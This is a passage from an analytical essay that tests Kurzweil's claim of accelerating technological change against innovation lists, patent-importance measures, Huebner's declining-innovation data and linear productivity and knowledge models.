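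Minor improvements usually push the ratio up as well. Compilers know recent decades in more detail and are tempted to enter several versions of a device, where a device from an earlier century would get one entry. But this can go the other way. The list of famous patents includes nine for sewing machines from 1846 to 1855 and eight for telephones from 1875 to 1880. Merging each group into one entry would cut the first half-century from 80 to 65 and turn the list's slight decline into a slight rise. (Some later inventions appear more than once too, such as the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.)

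If a list shows a low ratio despite better records and more inventors, it is stronger evidence against fast doubling than the raw count alone would be. The next two faults favor Kurzweil's side instead.

People can take decades to recognise an important innovation, so lists tend to include fewer innovations from the years just before they were compiled. De Groot and Franses call this the end effect. It lowers the ratio most when growth is fast, because fast growth concentrates innovations at the end of the period. With a ten-year doubling, the last 20 years of a half-century contain 77 percent of its innovations. If a compiler missed all of them, a true ratio of 32 would appear as 7. Ending the test a few decades before the list was compiled avoids this problem. The famous patents, which the economists gathered in the 2010s, meet this condition when the count stops at 1989.

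Editors may also give each period similar space. A book with one chapter per century, or a web page meant to cover all of history, will have roughly the same number of entries for each period, however much innovation there was. This pulls the ratio towards 1, so it hides decline as well as growth.

A list that gives each period equal space could completely hide a ten-year doubling. Silverberg notes that the sizes of innovations are highly skewed, with a few very large ones and many small ones. Suppose that innovations ten times as important are ten times as rare. With a doubling every decade, each half-century has 32 times as many innovations as the one before, and its ten most important are each about 32 times as important as their earlier counterparts. An editor who listed the top ten for each half-century would produce equal counts, and only the importance of the entries would grow.

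If compilers followed a strict quota for each year or decade, the counts per decade would vary less than in a Poisson process. The counts in the lists of basic innovations are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than in a Poisson process, which is evidence against such a quota. An editor who only tried to balance whole centuries would not reduce the variation between decades in this way. The famous patents, with 80, 75 and 71 entries, are consistent with that kind of balancing, so they are weak evidence that innovation was steady.

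Finally, a count gives every entry equal weight. The famous patents include the transistor and the nuclear reactor, but also a toothpick-making machine and Frank Zamboni's machine for resurfacing ice. The count understates the ratio if later entries are more important on average, and overstates it if they are less important.

### Turney's tests without counting

Turney proposed three ways to look for acceleration in the fossil record without counting innovations. If evolution is accelerating, life should spread faster and faster into sterile territory and recover sooner from catastrophes such as mass extinctions, and the average species should last less time before newer species displace it.

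A counterpart to the last test measures how long a technology survives before something replaces it. Kurzweil claims that the time a paradigm shift takes halves every decade. If lifetimes shrink at the same rate, technologies of a kind that lasted 16 years in the 1980s should last one year in the 2020s. Unlike a list of old patents, this test could cover the decades around 2001.

But Turney pointed out that technologies do not form species, so it is hard to decide when one has ended. Petrol cars from 1910 to 2010 could count as one technology or as dozens. The test is also biased, because many recent technologies are still in use and the recent ones that have ended are mostly those that failed quickly. Comparing only known lifetimes would therefore show them shrinking even if lifetimes in general were not.

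Turney also considered tracking a measure of performance, such as computing speed or the density of data on magnetic media. That avoids counting too, but he warned that such a measure may stop being appropriate when a very different technology arrives, such as quantum computers or holographic memory.

### How large a bias would have to be

Since every list has faults, the useful question is how large they would have to be. The three quantities combine as follows:

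true ratio = counted ratio × relative weight ÷ relative chance of being listed

Relative weight is the average importance of later entries divided by that of earlier entries. The relative chance of being listed is the chance that a later innovation is on the list divided by the chance that an earlier one is.

If two half-centuries have equal counts and the true ratio is 32, then the later entries are on average 32 times as important, compilers listed later innovations only 1/32 as often, or both are partly true. For example, later entries could be 5.7 times as important, with later innovations listed only 1/5.7 as often.

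If a list shows equal numbers of innovations in two successive 20-year periods, it is still consistent with a ten-year doubling if its total bias toward the earlier period is a factor of 4, which ordinary carelessness could produce. For two successive centuries, the bias would have to be a factor of 1,024. Long periods therefore make a better test, as long as the records of the earlier one are good enough.

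The bias would also have to keep growing. For the list of famous patents to be consistent with a steady ten-year doubling, the entries for 1890–1939 would have to outweigh those for 1840–1889 by a factor of 34, and those for 1940–1989 would have to outweigh the same early entries by a factor of about 1,150. Slow recognition cannot account for this, because it affects only the last few decades of a list. The bias would have to grow by about 7 percent a year for a century and a half, the same rate as the growth it is supposed to hide.

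A quota combined with very unequal innovations could explain this, as in the example of ten entries per half-century. But then the later entries should look much more important than the earlier ones. The earliest half-century in the list has the telephone, the incandescent lamp, the internal combustion engine, the alternating-current motor, reinforced concrete and cheap aluminium. The latest has the transistor, the nuclear reactor, the oral contraceptive, the laser and the microchip. Someone could reasonably rate the second group several times as important as the first. A factor of 1,150 is much harder to believe, unless importance means something like the gain in a machine's performance.

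### Weighting patents by their importance

Economists have tried to measure the weights rather than guess them, usually by counting how often later patents cite a given patent. This method fails for older patents because the US Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018.

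*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly and colleagues, 2021) measures a patent's importance by its wording instead. A patent counts as important if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* (2019), Papanikolaou gives the example that the first patent to mention "electricity" matters a great deal and the thousandth much less.

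They applied this to the text of more than nine million US patents. Each word in a patent gets a weight, which is higher the more often the patent uses the word and the rarer the word was in earlier patents. When the computer compares two patents, it uses the word's rarity at the date of the older one. Otherwise Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor would get little credit for the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents repeat. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0, for patents with no words in common, and 1, for patents that use the same words in the same proportions. Then

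importance = total similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

Kelly and colleagues take each patent's score, subtract the average for the year it was issued, and call the patent a breakthrough if its adjusted score is in the top 10 percent for the whole period. Several hundred thousand patents pass this generous threshold.

They checked the measure against their list of famous patents. On a scale where a typical patent ranks 0.5, the famous ones average 0.78 after the yearly adjustment, slightly better than the 0.75 they get from citations. The measure makes some odd mistakes, such as ranking Alfred Nobel's patent for dynamite at 0.09 and two sewing machine improvements from 1850 at the very top, as the appendix shows. Still, when the number of breakthroughs per person was one standard deviation higher, productivity grew faster by 0.5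 to 2 percentage points a year over the following decade.

Kelly and colleagues report breakthroughs by year, per thousand Americans, and find three waves.

| Wave | Main fields |
|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | telephone, electric light, railways |
| 1920–1935 | plastics, chemicals, manufacturing |
| from 1985 | computing, genetics, telecommunications |

The index falls between the waves, which steady exponential growth would not produce. A doubling every ten years would also have multiplied the number of breakthroughs by 4,096 over the 120 years from 1875 to 1995. The US population grew about sixfold in that time, so breakthroughs per person should have grown by a factor of nearly 700. The whole index runs between 0 and 0.1 breakthroughs per thousand people on a linear scale. If the 1990s had been 700 times as high as the 1870s, the earlier wave would be too small to see on the chart.

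Changes in what people patent may exaggerate the latest wave. Kelly and colleagues point to the rise of software patents, which resemble one another and so can make early ones seem influential. Their ten-year window can also cause undercounting, because it misses inventions whose influence took longer to build.

The yearly adjustment is a more serious problem for this test. Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average because changes in language and growth in the number of patents shift all of a year's scores together. But a real increase in the importance of the average patent would also shift them together, so the subtraction removes that too. The number of breakthroughs can rise only if the patent office grants more patents or if more of them score far above their year's average. The index is good evidence that the number of outstanding patents has not grown by 7 percent a year, but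 it cannot show whether a typical patent from 1995 is 32 or 1,000 times as important as one from 1875.

Kelly and colleagues' reasons for distrusting citations are also partly circular in a test of exponential progress. An index based on citations shows far more innovation after 1980 than before the Second World War. They reject that result partly because they accept the economic historian Robert Gordon's view that the inventions of 1850 to 1940 were at least comparable to recent ones, which a supporter of Kurzweil would dispute. The gaps in the citation records before 1947 are a better reason to reject the index because they do not depend on anyone's view of history.

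Another measure of patents avoids the yearly subtraction. It is based on whether later patents that cite an invention also cite the inventions it built on. If they don't, that suggests the invention has replaced its predecessors. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the subject, includes a 2017 study by Funk and Owen-Smith of 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005, which found that the average patent had become less disruptive. An invention can be valuable without displacing anything, so this does not prove that patents have become less important. But anyone who defends a ten-year doubling by arguing that innovations have grown more important needs a measure that rises about 32-fold in fifty years, whereas this one falls.

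## The view that innovation grows exponentially but slowly

Innovation could be accelerating much more slowly than Kurzweil thinks. If the number of important innovations grows by about 1 percent a year, it doubles about every 70 years, and each half-century brings about 1.6 times as many as the one before. The main evidence for growth at that pace comes from economists who were studying a different question.

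### Lists made to find waves

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff argued that economies rise and fall in waves of about half a century. Joseph Schumpeter proposed in 1939 that radical innovations start each upswing by creating new industries. Simon Kuznets, who reviewed Schumpeter's book, objected that innovations would then have to come in clusters, and that Schumpeter had no data showing they do. From the 1970s several researchers tried to supply the data by compiling dated lists of major innovations.

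Mensch used a list of 90 inventions and innovations, and concluded that firms turn to radical innovations late in a depression, when their existing products no longer earn enough. Haustein and Neuwirth extended his list to 182 entries in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (1982). They dated both the invention and the innovation for each entry, and found an average gap of 30 years. The economist J. J. van Duijn, who believed that the spread of innovations drives long waves, compiled another list.

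Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, compared several lists of innovations and found very little sign of waves before the mid-nineteenth century, but two waves after it. In later work he combined lists and counted each innovation once for every list that included it, which gave more weight to innovations that several compilers had chosen.

Silverberg and Verspagen merged the lists of Haustein and Neuwirth and of van Duijn into a single series from 1764 to 1976. They left out Kleinknecht's data because his series was much shorter, as de Groot and Franses explain. They counted an innovation once even if it appeared on both lists, and used the earlier date where the lists disagreed.

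The evidence for the waves turned out to be weak. In *Breaking the Waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that the long-wave authors had "stretched the statistical evidence too far". Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, suggested why people keep finding half-century waves in economic statistics. If a series fluctuates on every time scale, its largest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record, so the 100 to 150 years of data economists have had would seem to show a cycle of about 50 to 75 years. He thought innovations arrive at random and in clumps, around an exponential trend.

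The long-wave researchers mostly treated that trend as something to remove before looking for waves. This makes the lists more useful for testing Kurzweil's claim, because their compilers had reasons to care whether innovations bunched around depressions but no obvious stake in how much the pace grew over two centuries.

### How fast the count grew

In his review of the long-wave literature, Silverberg reports that in 1993 he and Lehnert found a highly significant exponential trend, with the innovation rate growing by 0.5 to 1 percent a year depending on the series. De Groot and Franses later estimated growth of 1.05 percent a year in the merged series. The table compares these estimates with a doubling every ten years. It uses logarithmic growth rates, so the doubling appears as 6.9 percent a year, equivalent to 7.2 percent compounded annually.

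| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Half-century era ratio | Rise in the rate over 212 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverberg and Lehnert, lowest | 0.5% | 139 years | 1.3 | 2.9-fold |
| Silverberg and Lehnert, highest | 1% | 69 years | 1.6 | 8.3-fold |
| de Groot and Franses | 1.05% | 66 years | 1.7 | 9.3-fold |
| Ten-year doubling | 6.9% | 10 years | 32 | 2.4 million-fold |

The last column covers the full span of the merged series. Leaving cycles aside, de Groot and Franses's published coefficients imply a trend that rises from about 3 innovations per decade in 1764 to 28 per decade in 1976. That adds up to about 235 innovations, more than 60 of them before 1876. If the rate had doubled every ten years and produced the same total, all but about seven would fall in the last fifty years, and probably none would fall before 1876.

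With that many entries, the standard error of the growth rate is about 0.12 percentage points if innovations are independent, which gives a 95 percent range of 0.8 to 1.3 percent a year. Innovations cluster, so the true range is wider, but 6.9 percent is nearly fifty standard errors above the estimate.

Kurzweil's comparison of 1900–1920 with the nineteenth century requires more than five times as much change per year in the later period, although he never claimed a ten-year doubling as far back as 1764. On the fitted trend, 1900–1920 averages only 1.8 times as many innovations per year as the nineteenth century. The list of famous patents gave a similar figure, at most 1.6.

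If the trend continued to 2100, the twentieth century would contain 62 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and the twenty-first would contain 177. Kurzweil's figures are 20 or 25 years for the twentieth century and 20,000 for the twenty-first. The slow-growth view therefore implies more progress than his in the last century, but less than a hundredth as much in this one.

### Could the entries have become more important?

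These regressions count all innovations equally, although Haustein and Neuwirth's original list gave each one an importance score between 1 and 100. They rated each innovation on its range of application and on its scientific and technical level, using a seven-step scale from 1 to 10 for each, and multiplied the two ratings. The phonograph scored 21 and conveyor-belt production 46. Silverberg and Verspagen dropped such weights because a Poisson model requires whole-number counts.

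Kurzweil's comparison would hold only if the average innovation of 1900–1920 were about three times as important as the average one of the nineteenth century. Such a difference is possible on a scale from 1 to 100. But Haustein and Neuwirth, who compiled and rated the entries, saw no long-term trend in either the number of innovations or the index weighted by importance. They admitted that the scores were far from exact, and a gradual rise is hard to see in such an irregular series.

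Their failure to see any trend also raises the possibility that 1 percent is too high. Their list has separate entries for integrated circuits, microprocessors, 16-bit microprocessors, a 16,384-bit memory chip, microcomputers and minicomputers. Someone compiling the list today might well merge several of these. Combining two lists could also add extra entries to the later decades if the compilers agreed on the great early inventions but picked different recent ones.

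For bias to explain the whole trend, however, an innovation from 1976 would have to be about nine times as likely to be on the list as one from 1764. That is a large bias, but much easier to believe than the bias needed to hide a ten-year doubling. The number of famous patents did not grow between 1840 and 1989, which is another reason to be unsure about the 1 percent growth rate.

### Whether growth slowed down or sped up

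A constant 1 percent may not be the best description of the merged series. Silverberg reports that he and Verspagen got a significantly better fit by adding a t² term and purely random clustering, so the percentage growth rate seems to have changed over time. The review describes the trend only as "more complex" and doesn't give the sign of the t² term, which determines whether growth slowed or sped up.

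If the sign is negative, innovation grew quickly at first and then levelled off. That would help reconcile the merged series with the famous patents, because most of the growth could have come before 1840, when the patent list begins. One percent would also be too high a guess for the late twentieth century.

A positive sign would help Kurzweil's case only slightly. If the growth rate had been zero in 1764 and had risen in a straight line, averaging 1.05 percent over the whole period, it would have reached 2.1 percent by 1976, a doubling time of 33 years. By 2001 the doubling time would still have been about 30 years. To reach a ten-year doubling time by 1976 along a straight line with the same average, the growth rate would have had to start at about minus 4.8 percent, which would mean that innovation was falling rapidly at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution.

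Double exponential growth could stay slow for longer than exponential growth and then steepen more sharply. It could produce both the observed ninefold rise and a ten-year doubling time in 1976 if the growth rate itself doubled about every 22 years. The number of innovations per year would then have risen about 3.4-fold between 1935 and 1970. But the cycles that de Groot and Franses fitted add up to a peak in 1934–1936 and a trough in 1967–1973, so the fitted number per year rose by less than the 44 percent that the trend alone would give.

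Slow recognition might account for some of this gap, since the lists date from around 1980 and their compilers may have overlooked recent innovations. But to explain all of it, they would have had to miss more than half of the innovations from around 1970, relative to their coverage of those from around 1935. That seems unlikely, given how many computer components Haustein and Neuwirth included. A ten-year doubling that began after 1976 would not appear in the series.

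The trend cannot extend indefinitely into the past either. If innovation had always grown by 1.05 percent a year, there would have been only about 28 basic innovations before 1764. The merged lists include innovations as minor as baking powder, safety matches and the zip fastener. By that standard, farming, pottery, the wheel, writing, iron, glass, paper, gunpowder, the compass, the mechanical clock, printing and the telescope would make up almost half of the 28. Growth before the Industrial Revolution must have been slower, so a steady exponential can at most describe the industrial era.

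### Why steady growth might be normal

The regressions do not explain why growth should be exponential. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, offers a reason in The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline*. He argues that people who ask whether technology is stagnating should compare the present with a baseline of at least exponential growth.

He starts from the historical record. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades under Moore's law. Energy use per person also grew exponentially for a couple of centuries, a trend that the writer J. Storrs Hall named the Henry Adams Curve. But that growth stopped around 1970, so even a trend that has lasted for centuries can end.

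Like Kurzweil, Crawford thinks that the S-curves of single technologies can add up to exponential growth. For that to happen, new technologies have to arrive more and more often, or each has to contribute more than the last. If they arrived at a constant rate and each contributed the same amount, the total would rise in a straight line.

Crawford attributes this to reinvestment. If an economy puts 10 percent of its resources into growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested, it grows by 3 percent a year. The growth rate stays constant as long as the share and the return do. This is essentially the simpler of Kurzweil's two models, and it does not determine how fast the economy grows either. With a return of 1.72 units instead of 1.3, the same economy would grow by 7.2 percent a year and double every decade. The argument is a reason to expect a constant growth rate, but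 the rate has to be estimated from data such as the innovation lists.

Haustein and Neuwirth found some support for exponential growth in the aggregate. World industrial production, energy consumption and English patents all grew roughly exponentially, and none of the three followed an S-curve. But the growth rates changed from one period to the next, and the growth in American patents was partly linear.

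### If ideas get harder to find

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb raised a well-known objection to expecting steady growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* they divided the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy, by the number of researchers working to produce it. This measure of research productivity has been falling. Keeping Moore's law going, for example, came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in 1971.

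Crawford accepts the finding but disputes what it means. The measure divides a percentage by an absolute number, so it stays constant only if doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander's calculation that if US growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, the economy would now be growing by 50 percent a year and the average income would be $50 million. Similarly, a successful start-up hires more people as it grows, and its managers do not worry that percentage growth per employee is falling.

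Crawford agrees that people solve the easy problems first. In the 1860s doctors could reduce deaths from infection by washing their hands, whereas today they have to sequence genomes and print mRNA. But he points out that research productivity was also falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was fastest. He thinks growth can stay steady because a research budget that is a constant share of a growing economy also grows.

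That works for money and equipment, but research also needs people. Once the share of people who do research reaches its limit, the number of researchers can keep growing exponentially only if the population does. World population grew roughly fivefold between 1764 and 1976, while the fitted innovation rate grew ninefold, so innovations per person less than doubled. Population growth may account for most of the slow exponential growth in innovation.

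Crawford cites projections that the world population will level off at around eleven billion by 2100, which he finds deeply worrying for progress. He is undecided about whether slower population growth has already slowed technology. The possible remedies he mentions include higher birth rates, biologically enhanced intelligence and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil's model does not have this problem, because in it new knowledge is produced by computing power, which can keep increasing after the population stops growing.

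## The view that innovation is steady or declining

If population growth explains most of the growth in innovation, the average person today may invent no more than the average person of 1850, and possibly less. The physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation per head peaked in the nineteenth century and that technology is approaching a limit. Other researchers find that knowledge or productivity grows by a constant amount each year, which means an era ratio of 1.

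### Huebner's count of events

Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book in which Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans list 8,583 important events. He used the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, which he dated to 1453, and divided each year's count by the world population. The ten-year averages are highest around 1845. His smoothed curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people and falls to about 6 by 2000.

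He wanted to decide between two models. If technology has no limit, he reasoned, innovation per head should rise exponentially, because every new technology gives people more to build on. The other model assumes a limit, in which case innovation per head should follow a bell curve, peaking about halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero. He meant an economic limit, since some things engineers could build, such as a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, would never pay for themselves.

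His fitted curve for the number of events a year per billion people is

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

where P is the world population in billions and t is the year. If the population were constant, this would be an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. A larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, and population growth moves the peak to 1873.

Adding up P × r over all time gives the total number of events that the limit allows. This calculation puts the world at 85 percent of the limit in 2004, 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. In 2024 the curve drops below 3 events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Huebner called this the "dark ages point", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), though in the paper he warned against treating the date as a precise prediction.

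### The totals behind the per-head figures

Testing Kurzweil's claim requires the total number of events, not the number per head. Even at Huebner's "dark ages point", eight billion people would produce about 24 events a year, while the few hundred million people of the Dark Ages produced about one at the same rate per head.

Huebner writes that the twentieth century had more events than the nineteenth, but that population grew by a larger factor. The average population of the twentieth century was about 2.6 times that of the nineteenth, so the ratio of twentieth-century events to nineteenth-century events must lie between 1 and 2.6. Multiplying his curve by population gives a more exact figure. The resulting total since 1453 is within about 1 percent of the 7,198 events he counted, so the totals for whole centuries should be reasonably close too.

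| Century | Events on Huebner's curve | Era ratio | Era ratio with ten-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | about 900 | | |
| 19th | about 1,900 | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 20th | about 3,400 | 1.8 | 1,024 |
| 21st (projected) | about 1,400 | 0.4 | 1,024 |

If innovation doubled every ten years, only about five of the 5,300 events of the last two centuries would fall in the nineteenth. The twentieth century had 1.8 times as many events as the nineteenth, which is much closer to the slow-growth view, where growth of 1 percent a year gives a ratio of almost 3. The best-known evidence for declining innovation therefore shows a rising total up to 2000.

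Huebner also fitted an exponential to his estimated level of technology between 1453 and 1873, before the decline he saw. It grows by 0.6963 percent a year, about a tenth of Kurzweil's rate, and so doubles every 100 years. Extended to 2004, it reaches 90 percent of the supposed limit, compared with 85 percent for the bell curve. The two models differ mainly in their forecasts, since the exponential passes 100 percent around 2019 and the bell curve never does.

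Huebner's case for a limit is weak. A bell curve has to fall to zero after its peak, whatever caused the decline to begin. The only alternative he considered was exponential growth in innovation per head, but innovation per head could also decline because problems get harder, even if there is no limit. He acknowledged that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than the economy, in which case artificial intelligence or better brains could reverse the decline.

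The book behind Huebner's list came out in 2004, so the list probably misses recent innovations whose importance was not yet clear. It also overcounts some recent events. Huebner points out that it has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which added little to the first. These entries make up about 4 percent of the events his curve gives for those years, too few to change the century ratio much.

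For his second series, Huebner divided the yearly number of US patents granted to residents by the country's population, and found a peak in 1916. This measure doesn't require choosing events, and the fast-growing populations of poor countries don't affect it. According to Reason (2005), the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. The US population grew about 2.8-fold between 1915 and 1999, so the yearly number of patents roughly doubled in 84 years. If it had doubled every decade, it would have grown more than 300-fold.

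### Replies to Huebner

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, agrees with Kurzweil that technological change is speeding up. In a review of Huebner's paper, quoted in stbalbach's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, he reported that US patents per head stood at 95 percent of their 1914 peak, according to newer figures. This counts against Huebner's bell curve, which would not recover after its peak. But it gives Kurzweil little support, because a return to the 1914 level per head is still very slow growth.

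Smart also argued that innovation is becoming harder to see. His example, in a New Scientist article reproduced in the blog post *Entering dark age of innovation nope* (2005), was the modern car. Designing it, building it and organising its supply chain take a huge amount of computation, but people no longer regard each step as an innovation. He is probably right that lists miss much of this. But a true century ratio of 1,024 would appear as 1.8 only if the book were more than 500 times less likely to include a given amount of change from the twentieth century than the same amount from the nineteenth.

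In his other explanation, Smart conceded more to Huebner. He suggested that as people grow richer and meet their needs for housing and transport, they may care less about new technology and more about personal growth. Innovation by humans would then level off naturally, as population growth does, while progress continued inside machines.

The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler objected to the forecast. In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), another copy of the New Scientist article, Drexler predicts that engineers will eventually build products atom by atom and says that no physical or economic obstacle prevents this. If he is right, Huebner's limit is far too low, but his argument concerns future technology and does not change the historical count.

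Theodore Modis, a physicist known for forecasting with S-curves, contributed *Discussion of Huebner Article* to the exchange. Dong and colleagues, who cite it in a later paper, pooled several lists of milestones and put the peak of innovation in the 1920s. *Innovation trends and industrial renewal in Finland and Sweden 1970–2013* (2018) mentions their paper alongside a book by Jan Vijg, who put the peak in the 1970s, and Kurzweil's collection of milestones, which shows no peak. The estimates range over a century, which suggests that the date of the peak depends heavily on the list of milestones used.

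In 2012 Michael Woodley checked Huebner's figures against other sources. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that they correlated at 0.865 with the figures in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which relies partly on how much space encyclopaedias give to each person, and at 0.853 with an index that Gary built in 1993 from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Woodley also counted the events in Bunch and Hellemans again and divided the count by the population of developed countries only. This index also correlated with Huebner's.

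These checks make it unlikely that the fall in innovation per head is a quirk of one book or of population growth in poor countries. But they are not fully independent, because Woodley's recount uses the same book as Huebner, and any two series that rise and fall over the same centuries will correlate highly. Gary's index shows the steepest decline, roughly fivefold per head in a century. Population grew almost fourfold in that time, so the yearly total would have fallen by about a fifth. A steady decline at that pace gives a century ratio of 0.8, the lowest that any of these lists implies for the past.

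### Counting innovations as they appear

Historical lists depend on what later writers remember. The study of Finland and Sweden instead counted an innovation when a trade journal ran an edited article about it at the time. This avoids the delay in recognizing innovations, and it includes products that later failed and historians would have forgotten.

The researchers read 15 journals in each country and found about 6,800 innovations between 1970 and 2013, 4,100 Swedish and 2,700 Finnish. They left out everything that appeared only as a product announcement, which removed about half of the original Finnish entries and a third of the Swedish ones. One Finnish journal supplied 30 percent of that country's innovations, but the trends look the same without it.

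The counts rose in both countries, despite a long slump in the 1980s. After 2000 the Finnish count levelled off and Sweden pulled ahead in total innovations, especially in machinery and information technology. The era ratio is therefore above 1, as expected under the slow-growth view. But doubling every ten years would have multiplied the yearly count by about 20 between 1970 and 2013, and doubled it during the 1980s.

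This evidence is useful because it covers the years around 2001. Limited journal space does not seem to have hidden a sharp rise in innovation, since the editors told the researchers that they covered every important innovation they could find, and most issues contained none. The method misses many services and improvements to production processes, because firms publicise new products more readily. The researchers also acknowledge that data from two small countries cannot show what happened to innovation worldwide.

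A longer Swedish series contradicts Huebner more directly. Taalbi (2019), in *Innovation waves and technological transitions*, counted innovations in Swedish engineering from 1909 to 2016 and found a long-run increase per head. Sweden's population grew about 1.8-fold in that time, so the yearly number of innovations must have grown by more than that, or at least 1.3-fold per half-century. Taalbi also found that products had become more complex, so a simple count understates the increase. However, Sweden went from fairly poor to rich during the century, and its share of the world's innovations may have risen too.

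### Does knowledge grow in a straight line?

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured knowledge itself instead of counting events. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, they applied an index of knowledge to 213 million publications and 7.6 million US patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose in almost a straight line, which gives an era ratio of about 1.

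The index treats each paper as a belief and each citation as something inherited from an earlier belief. It is the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits:

knowledge = Shannon entropy − structural entropy

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in the papers taken as separate items, and structural entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after sorting them into lines of descent. The difference is the uncertainty that the structure removes. In practice, a paper gains weight from each paper that cites it, plus a share of the citing paper's own weight, which is calculated the same way. A paper that nobody cites adds nothing. By this measure, 9 percent of publications contain 91 percent of the knowledge.

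Kang and colleagues calculated the index for every year from 1920 for publications and from 1990 for patents, because earlier citations are too sparse. They fitted straight lines and exponentials to the first 70 percent of each series, and the straight lines predicted the rest better. Individual fields also grew linearly, but their slopes occasionally changed, often around the time of a breakthrough. Kang and colleagues think people mistake these local bursts for exponential growth. The era ratio can be well above 1 across a change in slope, even though it is 1 on either side.

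The index has a serious weakness for this purpose because it is built from logarithms. If a thousand papers are equally likely to be cited, the Shannon entropy is about 10 bits, and each doubling of the number of papers adds one bit. The full index also depends on how the papers cite one another, but if a network doubles at regular intervals and keeps roughly the same shape, the index still gains about the same amount each time. A straight line is therefore roughly what one would expect from exponential growth in publications, regardless of how knowledge changed.

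Kang and colleagues could reply that the bends in the line do not coincide with changes in the number of publications, so the index must capture more than that number. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a bit is the right unit for adding up progress. They also acknowledge that the index is new, is not yet widely accepted, and does not take the content of the papers into account. The evidence about technology is even weaker, since the patent series covers only thirty years.

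As a check that does not use the index, they collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and measured the time from each conjecture to its proof. The average time showed no significant trend, which they took as a sign that mathematicians acquire knowledge at a steady pace. But the average time to proof is a poor measure of that pace. If mathematicians proved ten times as many conjectures a year, each after the same time, progress would be ten times as fast but the average would not change. Clearing a backlog of very old problems would even raise the average, making faster progress look slower. The list ends in 2019, so it omits the AI-assisted proofs of 2026.

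Counting the proofs is more informative. The list has about 20 conjectures proved between 1980 and 1999 and about 28 between 2000 and 2019, an era ratio of 1.4. A doubling every ten years predicts a ratio of 4. If that were the true ratio, the probability of so many proofs falling in the earlier period would be less than one in a thousand. The list comes largely from Wikipedia and covers only famous problems, so it is modest evidence, but it too covers the years around 2001.

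### Productivity that rises by constant amounts

Economists usually track technology through total factor productivity, a multiplier on the output that capital and labour produce. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains that nobody measures it directly. Economists take the growth in output, subtract the part due to more capital and labour, and call the remainder productivity growth. In the standard theory, total factor productivity grows by a constant percentage.

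In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon found that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it rises by about 0.0245 every year. It takes about forty years to double, and by then the percentage growth rate has halved. Philippon fitted a linear and an exponential model to the years 1947–1983 and used each to forecast the next 36 years. The linear forecast came close, while the exponential one predicted far too much growth. Across 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's.

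On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s never happened in the United States. Growth looked slow only because economists expected productivity to grow at a constant percentage rate.

However, Philippon identifies changes in the constant amount around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which he links to industrial revolutions and the spread of electricity. US productivity in 1890 equals 1 in the table.

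| Period | Country | Yearly gain | Multiple of the previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 4.1 |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 2.9 |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.4 |

The era ratio is 1 within each period and about 3 or 4 across a break, so innovation looks steady or accelerating depending on where the comparison starts. Combining the British figures before 1890 with the American figures after it gives about 8 times as much productivity growth in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth. That is equivalent to a doubling every 34 years, which is faster than most of the innovation lists show but still far below the ratio of 1,024 implied by a doubling every decade.

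Kurzweil's comparison of 1900–1920 with the nineteenth century requires the yearly rate to have risen more than fivefold. Philippon's figures, from the same joined series, show a threefold rise, which is also closer to that requirement than those lists come. The older figures are shaky, though, because Philippon estimated British productivity from income per person, partly by assuming that people worked constant hours.

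His explanation also bears on the feedback that Kurzweil relies on. A microscope helps chemists find new molecules, which improve people's health, but this progress would compound only if the molecules also helped someone build better microscopes. Philippon thinks most inventions add to the stock of knowledge without multiplying it. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, the exponential model implies that US labour productivity would be twice as high today, which he finds implausible. His own model implies that total output would be about 15 percent higher. He judges that growth under Moore's law, the example that best fits the exponential model, has been faster than linear but slower than exponential.

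### Objections to straight-line productivity

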